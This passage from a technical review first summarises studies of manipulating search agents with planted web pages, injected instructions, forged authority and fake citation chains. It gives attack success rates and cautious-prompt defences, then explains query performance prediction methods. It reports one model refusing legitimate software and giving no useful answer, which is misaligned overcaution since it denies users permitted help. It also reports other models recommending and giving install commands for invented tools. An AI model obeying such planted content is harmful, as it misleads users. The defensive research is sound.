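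In both tests, the results depended heavily on the model, and injected instructions were less effective than false evidence. When GPT-5 controlled its own searches in Dong and colleagues' test, it never followed injected instructions but remained vulnerable to other risks.

Forcing GPT-4.1-mini to search more also helped, lowering its ASR from 50% with three searches to 44% with six and 37% with nine. When the model could choose how many searches to run, its ASR stayed at about 74% regardless of the limit. Only the first search returned the manipulated page, so an attacker who also prepared pages for the follow-up queries would presumably reduce this benefit.

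The ranking of models can even reverse between tests. With invented brands on the top three pages, Luo and Chen fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 13.3%, the lowest rate of their 12 models. Their main test was in Chinese, but a smaller English version gave rates within ten percentage points of the Chinese ones for eight of the 12 models, so language is probably not the main cause. Their models also received a fixed set of pages and couldn't search again. The reversal may have occurred because a genuine review with one name changed has few of the signs of coordination that Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected in SearchGEO, but neither team tested this. A developer who relied on either ranking alone could choose a model poorly suited to resisting a different attack.

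### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these tests have successors. SearchGEO included Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did only somewhat better than Gemini 3 Flash, at 25.8%. In September 2026, Bi and colleagues tested later versions of several others, including Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3, the successors to SearchGEO's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. They asked 120 questions about consumer products and presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside a plausible guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings, certificates and test reports. The table shows how often agents that came across an invented brand endorsed it. The last column shows the results for the third condition when a prompt told the agent to be cautious.

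| Model | Bare claim | Plausible context | Apparent support | Apparent support, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 38.1% |

These figures don't show that newer models are easier to manipulate than the ones in SearchGEO, because Bi and colleagues count only cases where the agent saw the invented brand, and they count weak praise such as "worth considering" as endorsement. But the problem clearly still existed in mid-2026. The companies' current leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, came out after these tests.

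It is less clear whether reasoning helps. In the same study, switching reasoning on lowered the rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Luo and Chen found that reasoning raised the rate in two smaller models, including by 18 points in Qwen3.5-9B. Bi and colleagues' agents could use their reasoning to look for more evidence, whereas the smaller models could only think longer about the pages they were given.

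### Telling an agent to be careful

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote one with a ranking of evidence types and instructions to look for two or three independent sources and treat all web content as potentially hostile. They also tried the standard setup of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, cautious prompt | ASR, OpenClaw |
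|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt lowered every overall attack success rate, but not the rate for every kind of attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of citation chains rose from 66% to 68%. Asking for several independent sources helps little if the planted pages appear to provide them. OpenClaw raised the success rate of forged authority from 27% to 59% on Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it on the other two models. The researchers didn't identify which part of the framework was responsible.

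The agents in OpenClaw also needed an instruction to search. Without it, MiniMax-M2.7 searched in only 0.3% of cases, and its ASR would have been misleadingly low because it rarely saw a planted page.

Other tests of warnings have had equally mixed results. Dong and colleagues found reminders largely ineffective. A separate filter built on GPT-4.1-mini roughly halved the attack success rate, although it caught only 44% of the unreliable pages. The same model often followed such pages when it was the agent. Similarly, some models in the track-record experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu identified the better source but did not use it. In Luo and Chen's test, a sceptical prompt raised the attack success rate for proprietary models by 24 points on average.

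In Bi and colleagues' test, the cautious prompt raised the share of cases in which agents found independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%, and it lowered endorsements for most models. But it also made answers less useful for all ten models, by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the agents used about a quarter more tokens.

A more specific instruction may work better than a general warning. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one seller-controlled source at a time to promote a flawed product, which increased how often the product appeared in the top three recommendations by up to 83 percentage points. A defensive prompt lowered that rate by up to 15 points. Requiring the model to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products lowered it by up to 39 points. Neither method fully restored the recommendations to what they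 were without the attack.

### Rejecting real software and accepting fake

An agent that is too suspicious makes a different mistake, which Chen and colleagues found in the model with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). They asked about skills, which are add-ons that let an agent do a new job, such as managing an inbox or running payroll. A bad recommendation is riskier here because the user may install the software. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code ChatGPT took from an unreliable GitHub page.

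Each of ten questions about OpenClaw came once with real search results and once with three planted pages promoting an invented skill.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted pages: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

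Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld useful help whether the pages were real or planted. GPT-5.4-mini helped in both cases, and with the planted pages it gave the exact command for installing the invented skill. So neither model's behaviour distinguished real software from fake. A test with only the planted pages would have given Claude a perfect score.

GPT-5.4-mini failed here despite resisting more than 99% of the attacks in the main test. In that test, it could often recommend well-known supplements or password managers that it had learned about in training. It probably hadn't learned about new add-ons for agents. Luo and Chen's results fit this explanation, since their models resisted best in categories where they had reliable knowledge of the real brands. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, named the invented brand in response to every question about restaurants but only 20% of questions about phones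 and computers.

The GPT models' excessive trust extended beyond OpenClaw, while Claude's excessive suspicion seemed specific to it. When tested with invented skills for OpenClaw and two other agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude accepted none. But Claude rejected no legitimate software in 11 checks on other products. Its suspicion also depended on the stakes. When the researchers changed four tasks so that the skill only read information, for example by summarizing flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped calling the software fake or unsafe, but it still gave no useful answer in 75% of those cases.

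### Testing for both errors

The main SearchGEO test can't detect over-rejection, because every product it scores is invented. To detect it, a test needs real products that the agent is as unlikely to know as the invented ones, such as software released after the agent's training ended.

| What the agent finds | What it should do | Error this catches |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pages about a new but real product | Recommend it if it fits, with any necessary caveats | Rejecting whatever is unfamiliar |
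| Planted pages about an invented product, among genuine results | Leave it out and still answer from the genuine pages | Gullibility, or giving up on the question |
| A seller's page with accurate claims | Use the claims that the evidence supports | Rejecting anything that looks like marketing |

Wen and colleagues have a useful control for the last row. They rewrote each seller's page truthfully in the same ten-line format as the manipulated version, so the format alone can't explain a difference in the agent's answers between the two versions.

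Attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count cases where the agent gives up, so those cases need their own measure. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score "paralysis", in which planted text makes the agent refuse to answer, separately from acceptance of the false claim.

The tester should also log which pages the agent saw, as Bi and colleagues do, and report a separate ASR for each type of attack. Tasks should range from reading information to installing software, since Claude's rejections changed with the stakes. The tester should report the share of real products that the agent handles usefully alongside the share of invented products that it recommends. If a new prompt lowers both by the same amount, the agent has become more reluctant but no better at telling real products from invented ones.

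## Estimating retrieval quality without relevance labels

To calculate nDCG@10, somebody has to mark which documents are relevant. Nobody does this for the queries an agent writes during a task, so the agent needs an estimate, which query performance prediction (QPP) can provide. Researchers developed QPP for search engines with human users, to identify queries that needed rewording or a slower, more careful ranking. *Predicting Query Performance* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2002) introduced one of the earliest methods, the clarity score.

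A pre-retrieval predictor uses only the query and statistics about the collection, so it can run before the search and gives the same estimate for every retriever. A post-retrieval predictor also uses the results' scores, text, or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the results). According to *PQPP* (2024), a benchmark for image generation and image search, earlier studies of text search found post-retrieval predictors more accurate.

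To test a predictor, researchers take queries with human relevance judgments and check how well the predictor ranks them from best results to worst. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, the share of query pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.4 means that the predictor orders 70% of pairs correctly and 30% wrongly. Most of the figures below come from the TREC Deep Learning track, which had 43 test queries in 2019, 54 in 2020, 53 in 2021 and 76 in 2022. These sets are small, and with 43 queries a useless predictor will often score 0.1 by luck and occasionally 0.2.

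### Inverse document frequency

The simplest pre-retrieval predictor measures how rare the query's words are. Rare words narrow a search, while common ones match almost everything. For a collection of *N* documents, of which *nₜ* contain the word *t*, the average inverse document frequency (IDF) of a query with |*q*| words is

$$\mathrm{AvgIDF}(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\log_{10}\frac{N}{n_t}$$

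Suppose a collection has a million pages, of which 100 contain "Marlow", 10,000 contain "boiler" and 100,000 contain "pressure". Dividing the collection size by each count and taking base-10 logarithms gives 4, 2 and 1, so the query "Marlow boiler pressure" scores their average, 2.33. A vaguer query of three words that each occur in 100,000 pages scores 1. Using a different base would rescale the scores but leave the queries in the same order.

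IDF suits retrievers that match words, and it needs only word counts. But it ignores the results, so "Marlow boiler pressure" scores 2.33 whether or not any page answers the question. A misspelled word can also look highly specific because few pages contain it.

### Clarity

The clarity score compares the words in the top results with the words in the whole collection. If a search has found a coherent topic, some words should be much more common in the results than elsewhere. If the results are a jumble, their vocabulary should look like that of the collection. As Vlachou and Macdonald (2023), in *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, explain, the method treats the collection as a sample of irrelevant text and takes distance from it as a good sign. The formula is

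$$\mathrm{Clarity}(q)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid q)\,\log_2\frac{P(w\mid q)}{P(w\mid C)}$$

where *P*(*w*|*q*) is the share of word *w* in the top documents, with better matches counting for more, and *P*(*w*|*C*) is its share in the collection.

In a small collection about heating, "boiler" and "pressure" might each make up 1/16 of all words. In the top results for a query containing both words, they might each make up 1/4. All other words, treated as a single word, then make up 7/8 of the collection and 1/2 of the results. The two query words each contribute 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.5, and the rest contributes 0.5 × log₂ 0.571 = −0.40, so the clarity is about 0.60. Results with the same mix of words as the collection would score 0.

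Computing clarity requires the text of the results and word counts for the whole collection. An agent on the open web doesn't have those counts and would have to borrow them from another body of text. Clarity can also be high when the results are about the wrong topic. Five pages about tyres for the C4 car, for example, would have a very distinctive vocabulary, so they would score well.

### The spread of retrieval scores

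Normalized query commitment (NQC) needs only the scores. Its formula is the standard deviation of the top *k* scores, divided by a normaliser:

$$\mathrm{NQC}(q)=\frac{1}{|s(q,C)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(s(q,d_i)-\bar{s}\bigr)^2}$$

Here *s*(*q*, *dᵢ*) is the score of the document in place *i*, *s̄* is the average of the *k* scores, and *s*(*q*, *C*) is the score the whole collection would get if it were one document.

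In this example, the normaliser is 1. List A has scores of 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3, which average 7. The differences from the average are 5, 2, −1, −2 and −4, and their squares add up to 50. Dividing by five gives 10, and the square root is 3.16. List B has scores of 7.2, 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, which also average 7. Its squared differences add up to 0.10, dividing by five gives 0.02, and the square root is 0.14.

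NQC therefore predicts much better results for list A, where the first two documents score well above the rest, than for list B, where the first and fifth scores are nearly equal. Scores this close together suggest that the documents share a few words with the query without being about it. Weighted information gain (WIG), a related predictor, subtracts the collection's score from the average of the top scores. It would rate the two lists the same if the collection's score were the same for both.

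The normaliser matters because longer queries tend to produce higher scores in systems that add up word matches. Doubling every score in list B would double its standard deviation without improving the results. A developer who leaves the normaliser at 1 should compare only queries of similar length. The choice of *k* also matters. In *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*, Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) tried values from 5 to 1,000 and chose the one that worked best on a different year's queries.

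### Why NQC fails on neural rerankers

Many search systems find candidates with BM25, the standard formula for matching words, and then pass them to a reranker. MonoT5, a common reranker, reads the query together with each candidate and estimates how relevant the candidate is. NQC does badly on the reranker's scores. In *RAQG-QPP*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) measured an average τ of 0.03 between NQC and nDCG@10 on the 2019 and 2020 queries, which means NQC ordered barely more than half of the query pairs correctly. Meng and colleagues measured 0.30 and 0.40 for NQC on BM25 alone.

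One reason is that the scores have a ceiling. Suppose a reranker scores documents from 0 to 1 and gives five excellent documents 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and five useless ones 0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Every score in the second list is 0.93 lower than its counterpart in the first, so both lists have a standard deviation of 0.01 and NQC can't distinguish them.

A longer list doesn't solve the problem. If a share *p* of the documents is relevant and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That gives 0.3 when 10% are relevant, 0.5 when half are, and 0.3 again when 90% are. Once more than half the documents are relevant, a higher share of relevant documents lowers the estimate.

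The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation, because NQC also reached only 0.10 on RankLlama, a reranker whose scores have no fixed range. RankLlama's training may teach it to put documents in the right order without making the gaps between scores meaningful. However, NQC is one of the better predictors for dense retrievers, which are neural systems that rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

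### MaxScore

MaxScore is simply the highest score in the list:

$$\mathrm{MaxScore}(q)=\max_i\,s(q,d_i)$$

It is 12 for list A and 7.2 for list B. For the two reranked lists it is 0.98 and 0.05, which separates the excellent documents from the useless ones, as NQC failed to do. It suits neural rerankers and dense retrievers, whose scores are easier to compare across queries. Tian and colleagues used it on both MonoT5 and the dense retriever E5 in their tests with Search-R1. On BM25 it has the same problem with query length as NQC without its normaliser.

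MaxScore also takes little enough computation to run after every search. But it depends on only one document's score, so a list with one good match and nine bad ones gets the same estimate as a list with ten good ones.

### Coherence and volume of the embeddings

If a dense retriever has done well, its top documents should resemble one another more than the documents far down the list do. Vlachou and Macdonald noticed this pattern when they compared a query with a perfect nDCG@10 to one that scored 0.19. They turned it into a predictor called A-Pair-Ratio. For each pair of documents, it multiplies the similarity between the two documents by each document's similarity to the query.

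$$A_{ij}=(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)(\phi_i\cdot\theta_q)(\phi_j\cdot\theta_q),\qquad \text{A-Pair-Ratio}=\frac{\overline{A}_{\text{top}}}{\overline{A}_{\text{bottom}}}$$

Each φ is a document's embedding, θ is the query's embedding, and the bar means an average over all pairs in a group, including each document paired with itself. Tian and colleagues compared the first five of the top 50 documents with the last five.

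In an example with two documents in each group and embeddings of length 1, the top two have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the query and 0.9 to each other. The four products are 0.81, 0.64, 0.648 and 0.648, which average 0.687. The bottom two have similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the query and 0.4 to each other. Their products are 0.25, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08, which average 0.143. The ratio of the top average to the bottom average is about 4.8. A list that was equally coherent from top to bottom would score about 1.

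Dense-QPP, in the form that Tian and colleagues used, asks how tightly the top documents and the query sit together. It measures the volume of the smallest box that encloses their embeddings:

$$V(q)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\max_{x\in X}x_j-\min_{x\in X}x_j\Bigr)$$

*X* contains the query and the top documents, and *m* is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a query at (0.5, 0.5) and documents at (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5) fit in a box 0.2 wide and 0.2 high, with a volume of 0.04. If the documents are instead at (0.9, 0.2), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.5), the box measures 0.8 by 0.6 and its volume is 0.48. A smaller box should mean better results, so a developer has to reverse the scale, for example by taking the negative logarithm. That gives 3.2 for the tight group and 0.7 for the loose one. The logarithm also keeps the number manageable, since multiplying hundreds of small widths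 gives a value too small for ordinary software to store.

Meng and colleagues tested a different method with the same name. Theirs adds random noise to the query's embedding, searches again and measures how much the results change.

Both A-Pair-Ratio and the volume method need embeddings. A developer could compute embeddings for BM25 results, but Tian and colleagues consider this impractical, because anyone who has them might as well use them to improve the search.

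### BERT-QPP

BERT-QPP learns to predict a chosen score, such as nDCG@10, from the query and the top document. It uses BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. There are two versions. The cross-encoder reads the query and the document together and converts the resulting representation *h* into an estimate, with weights *w* and *b* that it learns from judged queries:

$$\hat{m}=w^{\top}h(q,d_1)+b$$

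The bi-encoder reads them separately and compares the two representations, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\hat{m}=\cos\bigl(h(q),\,h(d_1)\bigr)$$

For example, the representations (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* that the bi-encoder is faster because it can process documents in advance, while the cross-encoder can pick up finer detail.

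BERT-QPP depends heavily on its training labels. MS MARCO, the usual training collection, marks only about one relevant passage per query, although many more may exist. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a Spearman correlation of only 0.03 for BERT-QPP when it was trained on these labels, and 0.30 after a larger model had filled in the missing ones.

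BERT-QPP may not be worth training. Vlachou and Macdonald used MonoT5's score for the top document as the predictor instead, and it beat both versions of BERT-QPP in most of their tests. On ANCE, a dense retriever, the MonoT5 score's correlation (τ) with nDCG@10 was 0.29 and 0.24 in the two years, compared with 0.12 and 0.04 for the cross-encoder version of BERT-QPP. They conclude that BERT-QPP in effect estimates whether the top document is relevant.

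### How accurate these predictors are

The table gives Kendall's τ with nDCG@10. Meng and colleagues measured the first five rows, and Vlachou and Macdonald measured the last two with their own setup, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

| Predictor | BM25, 2019 | BM25, 2020 | ANCE, 2019 | ANCE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| WIG | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
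| NQC | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| BERT-QPP (cross-encoder) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Dense-QPP (noise version) | – | – | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| MaxScore | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Even the best of these predictors orders only about seven pairs in ten correctly. The figures also depend on the setup. For NQC on ANCE with the 2020 queries, Vlachou and Macdonald measured 0.08, while Meng and colleagues measured 0.29. A predictor that does well on one measure may also do badly on another. On a second dense retriever, TCT-ColBERT, A-Pair-Ratio had a τ of 0.36 with nDCG@10 on the 2020 queries but −0.24 with a measure of how high the first relevant document ranks.

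Chifu and colleagues compared predictors of retrieval quality on four collections and found that the predictors' accuracy depended most on the collection and next on the retriever. A developer therefore can't expect accuracy measured on MS MARCO to hold on a company's files, and can reliably judge a predictor only by testing it with queries on the agent's own collection.

A predictor that can spot difficult queries won't necessarily help an agent choose between search tools. In *Breaking Flat*, Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly (2026) found that predicting the best retriever for a query is considerably harder than predicting which queries a single retriever will perform poorly on. Different predictors did best at the two tasks.

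### Asking a language model to judge each document

A language model can also judge relevance in place of a human assessor. In QPP-GenRE, a method by Meng and colleagues, a model reads the query with one passage at a time and outputs "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". The method then calculates nDCG@10, or any other measure, from those labels as if people had supplied them.

Suppose the model labels the first and third of ten results relevant. With the usual credit for rank, the list earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order of two relevant documents would earn 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the estimate is 0.92. If the model keeps reading and finds another relevant document in 40th place, the best possible total rises to 2.13 and the estimate falls to 0.70. Judging only the top ten can therefore make a search look better than it was. (The paper's own formula gives second place full credit, which changes these figures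 but not the method.)

Meng and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B on human judgments for 6,980 queries, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. When the model judged 200 passages per query, τ for BM25 was 0.47, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.25 for the years 2019 to 2022. These values were much higher than those of older methods in 2019 and 2021, but only slightly higher in 2020 and 2022. For ANCE, τ was 0.48 and 0.34. Judging more than 200 passages brought no improvement, and judging only ten gave τ values between 0.25 and 0.48 on BM25.

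Labeling each passage individually is essential. When the researchers showed LLaMA-7B the top ten passages and asked for a single number instead, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.20 on BM25, and training raised it to 0.25 at best. The labels also let a developer see which passages the model misjudged. LLaMA-7B mostly missed relevant passages, so it tended to underestimate how high the first relevant one ranked. The models that Guo and colleagues used for the same method accepted too many irrelevant passages instead. A developer should check which way a new judge errs before relying on its numbers.

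A system that already has a reranker may not need a separate judge. Meng and colleagues counted a document as relevant if its RankLlama score reached a threshold, and this predicted nDCG@10 better than using LLaMA-7B as the judge. However, RankLlama was trained on far more data, and the threshold needs tuning.

The method needs one model call for each passage, which is much more computation than NQC needs. Meng and colleagues report that it is still 20 times faster than reranking with GPT-4, so a system could use it to decide when a slower reranker is worth running. They recommend it for legal and patent search, where users can wait longer for an accurate estimate.

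### Borrowing evidence from similar queries

RAQG-QPP gets round NQC's weakness on rerankers by running similar queries on BM25, where NQC works. It combines the estimates as

$$\hat{\phi}(q)=(1-\lambda)\,\phi(q)+\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{q'}\sigma(q,q')\,\phi(q')}{\sum_{q'}\sigma(q,q')}$$

where φ(*q*) is the NQC of the original query on the reranker, φ(*q′*) is the NQC of each variant on BM25, and σ measures how far the two queries' top results overlap. The weight λ sets how much the variants count. If the original scores 0.2 and two variants score 0.6 and 0.3 with overlaps of 0.8 and 0.4, the weighted average of the variants is (0.48 + 0.12) / 1.2 = 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the final estimate is 0.35.

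The system finds variants in a log of real queries. For "how are some sharks warm blooded", the closest match was a question about whether snakes are warm or cold blooded, which has the right form but is about the wrong animal. The system therefore searches the log again using the text of the document known to answer each match, and in this example the second search returned queries about sharks. A language model can then write new variants, using one or two of the retrieved queries as examples.

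When MonoT5 reranked BM25's results, one retrieved variant raised τ with nDCG@10 from 0.03 to 0.26. Five generated variants raised it to 0.27, whether or not the model had seen an example. The retrieved examples helped more for AP@100, which also rewards finding all the relevant documents. τ with AP@100 rose from 0.17 with NQC alone to 0.41 with variants generated without examples and 0.44 with variants generated with examples.

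Most of the gain depends on BM25. When Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald also ran the retrieved variants through MonoT5, the method's τ correlation with nDCG@10 fell from 0.26 to 0.06. When TCT-ColBERT replaced BM25 as the source of candidates for MonoT5, the method's best τ dropped to 0.13, below BERT-QPP's 0.22.

A bad variant can make the estimate worse. For "is caffeine a narcotic", the model wrote a broader question about caffeine's effects on the nervous system and dropped the word "narcotic". The method needs a query log, a search for every variant and, for generated variants, a language model. The researchers used a compressed version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to limit the computing resources needed.

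### Rerankers that estimate their own performance

Some language models rerank by reading all the candidates at once and writing out a new order. They give no scores, so NQC and MaxScore can't be computed. Guo and colleagues tested whether the model itself can estimate the quality of its ranking, using 100 passages per query retrieved by BM25.

In the first approach, self-consistency, the model produces one main ranking and 20 more with some randomness, and software measures how closely the 20 agree with the main one. If the main ranking and a sample share seven of their top ten passages, their agreement is 0.7. A weighted version for nDCG gives more weight to agreement near the top. For four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this version's Spearman correlation with nDCG@10 was between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.27 to 0.37 for judging each passage. It was also better calibrated.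 Its expected calibration error, which here compares predicted nDCG with true nDCG, was 0.15 to 0.18, compared with 0.20 to 0.39.

Measuring self-consistency requires 21 rankings instead of one, and it can underestimate or overestimate ranking quality. If a topic has many relevant passages, the model may put different good ones on top each time, so agreement is low although every ranking is fine. If the model makes the same mistake every time, agreement is perfect although every ranking is wrong.

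Asking the model to state its confidence adds almost no computation, but it didn't work: most answers were above 0.8 regardless of ranking quality, and larger models were no better. Training helped a great deal. In one version, Verb-Num, the model learns to write a single quality score after its ranking. In the other, Verb-List, it writes a 1 or a 0 for each top passage, and software calculates the score. The table shows averages over the four years for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to rerank.

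| Method | Spearman | ECE | Extra work for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-QPP, with the fuller labels | 0.30 | 0.41 | One pass through a small model |
| Judging each passage with Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.22 | One call to a larger model per passage |
| Verb-Num | 0.56 | 0.39 | A few extra tokens |
| Verb-List | 0.55 | 0.19 | A few extra tokens |

(Spearman's coefficient usually comes out higher than Kendall's τ on the same data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

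Verb-Num ranks queries slightly better than Verb-List, but its nDCG predictions are far too high. An agent that only has to pick the worst of several searches could use either. One that acts whenever predicted nDCG falls below 0.5 would do better with Verb-List. But Verb-List is less well calibrated on unfamiliar queries. Its ECE was 0.06 on held-out queries from the training collection, where Qwen3-32B had supplied most of the labels, and 0.19 on the TREC queries with human labels. Qwen3-32B overrated relevance, and the trained models learned to do the same.

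In this experiment, Guo and colleagues used only rerankers from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, and they did not test whether reasoning at length would help a reranker judge its own ranking. Current models may well state their confidence more accurately, but a developer would have to test that.

### Choosing a predictor

Every method here estimates whether documents are relevant, not whether their claims are true. Most also produce one number for the whole list of results, so an agent can't use them to decide which of five pages to believe. MaxScore and BERT-QPP use only the top document. Only the methods that label each passage assess the lower-ranked documents individually.

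The raw numbers also need careful interpretation. An NQC of 3.16 is meaningful only when compared with the NQC of other queries on the same retriever and collection, and it shouldn't be read as a probability or an nDCG.

The choice depends mainly on what the search tool returns. The web results Chen and colleagues describe come without scores, so an agent with such a tool can't compute NQC or MaxScore and has to work from the text.

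| What is available | Predictor to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the query, before searching | Average IDF | Ignores the results |
| Result text and word counts for the collection | Clarity | Weak on BM25 in some years and useless on ANCE |
| BM25 scores | NQC or WIG | Needs the collection's score to compare queries of different lengths |
| Scores from a reranker such as MonoT5 | MaxScore | Reflects only the top document |
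| Reranker scores, BM25 and a log of past queries | RAQG-QPP | Extra searches, and bad variants can mislead it |
| Scores and embeddings from a dense retriever | NQC, then A-Pair-Ratio | Results vary between test sets and measures |
| Embeddings but no scores | Dense-QPP (volume version) | Scale needs reversing, and it ignores the order of the results |
| Many judged queries for the same retriever | BERT-QPP, compared with MonoT5's score for the top document | Needs retraining for each retriever and measure |
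| Text without scores, and time for extra model calls | Relevance labels from a language model | One call per passage |
| A language model that writes out rankings | Verb-List if training is possible, otherwise self-consistency | Training labels, or about 20 extra rankings |

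## Checking how well the estimates predict the agent's answer

A predictor of nDCG@10 helps an agent only if better search results lead to better answers. To test this, researchers take questions with known answers, compute the predictor for each search and correlate it with the quality of the answer. They usually measure quality with F1, which compares the words in the answer with those in a reference. Suppose the reference is "Charles, Prince of Wales" and the agent answers "Prince Charles". Both of the answer's words are in the reference (a precision of 1), but they make up only half of it (a recall of 0.5). F1 combines the two as 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

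### The first search and the final answer

In July 2025, Tian and colleagues ran this test on two similar agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The agents answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a widely used set with answers from Wikipedia. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The retriever was BM25, E5, or BM25 with MonoT5 reranking its first 20 results. The agents averaged only 2 to 2.5 searches per question, so the researchers used only the estimate for the first query. The table gives the Spearman correlation between that estimate and the F1 of the final answer.

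| Predictor | Search-R1: BM25 | Search-R1: MonoT5 | Search-R1: E5 | R1-Searcher: BM25 | R1-Searcher: MonoT5 | R1-Searcher: E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| MaxScore | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Dense-QPP (volume version) | – | – | 0.19 | – | – | 0.08 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | – | – | 0.25 | – | – | 0.03 |

All the correlations are positive but weak. In ordinary retrieval, where the target is the quality of the ranking itself, predictors can reach correlations above 0.5.

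A-Pair-Ratio was the best predictor for Search-R1 and the worst for R1-Searcher, although both agents used the E5 retriever and answered the same questions. So a developer can't choose a predictor based on the retriever alone. Tian and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 makes better use of its documents, so poor ones harm its answers more. Search-R1's average F1 with E5 was 0.57, against 0.37 for R1-Searcher, which had not been trained on Natural Questions.

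The average estimate fell from the first search to the fifth for every predictor except NQC on MonoT5, where NQC doesn't work anyway. Only questions that the agent couldn't settle quickly reach a fifth search, so the later averages come from harder questions and could fall even if the agent's queries didn't get worse. Some queries do drift, though. In one case, the question was just a singer's name and a line from a song, and Search-R1's queries drifted off topic before it gave a wrong answer.

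Agents that searched more tended to have lower F1 scores. The correlation between the number of searches and F1 was between −0.28 and −0.32 for Search-R1 and between −0.11 and −0.19 for R1-Searcher. In five of the six combinations of agent and retriever, the number of searches predicted answer quality better than the best QPP method did. However, the full count is available only when the agent has finished, whereas the QPP estimate is available after one search.

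### What a correlation of 0.25 means

A correlation is easier to interpret as the chance of putting two random questions in the right order. If the estimates and the answer scores are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and any relationship between them is linear), a Spearman coefficient of ρ gives

$$P(\text{right order})=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

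The inner part converts Spearman's coefficient into the ordinary correlation, and the rest converts that into a probability. For a ρ of 0.25, the inner part is 0.261, its arcsine is 0.264, and dividing by π gives 0.084. The probability is therefore about 58%.

| Spearman's coefficient | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.40 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 67% |

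Guessing would get 50%. The same formula gives the share of above-median answers among questions with above-median estimates. At 0.25, if an agent distrusted every search in the lower half of the estimates, 42% of those searches would still lead to above-median answers.

F1 scores don't follow a bell curve, because many answers score exactly 0 or 1. Suppose instead that every answer is right or wrong and that half are right, which is close to Search-R1's 48% of exact matches with E5. Two randomly chosen answers then tie half the time. When they don't, the right one has the higher estimate with probability 0.5 + ρ/√3, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.25 and 73% for 0.40. This probability is the AUROC. The best of these predictors is clearly better than guessing, but far from good enough to accept or reject a single answer.

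### Two things to predict

An agent might want to know whether its answer will be good, or whether the documents will improve it. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat these as separate targets. Answer quality is the F1 of the answer that the model gives with the documents. Context utility is that score minus the F1 of the answer it gives without them:

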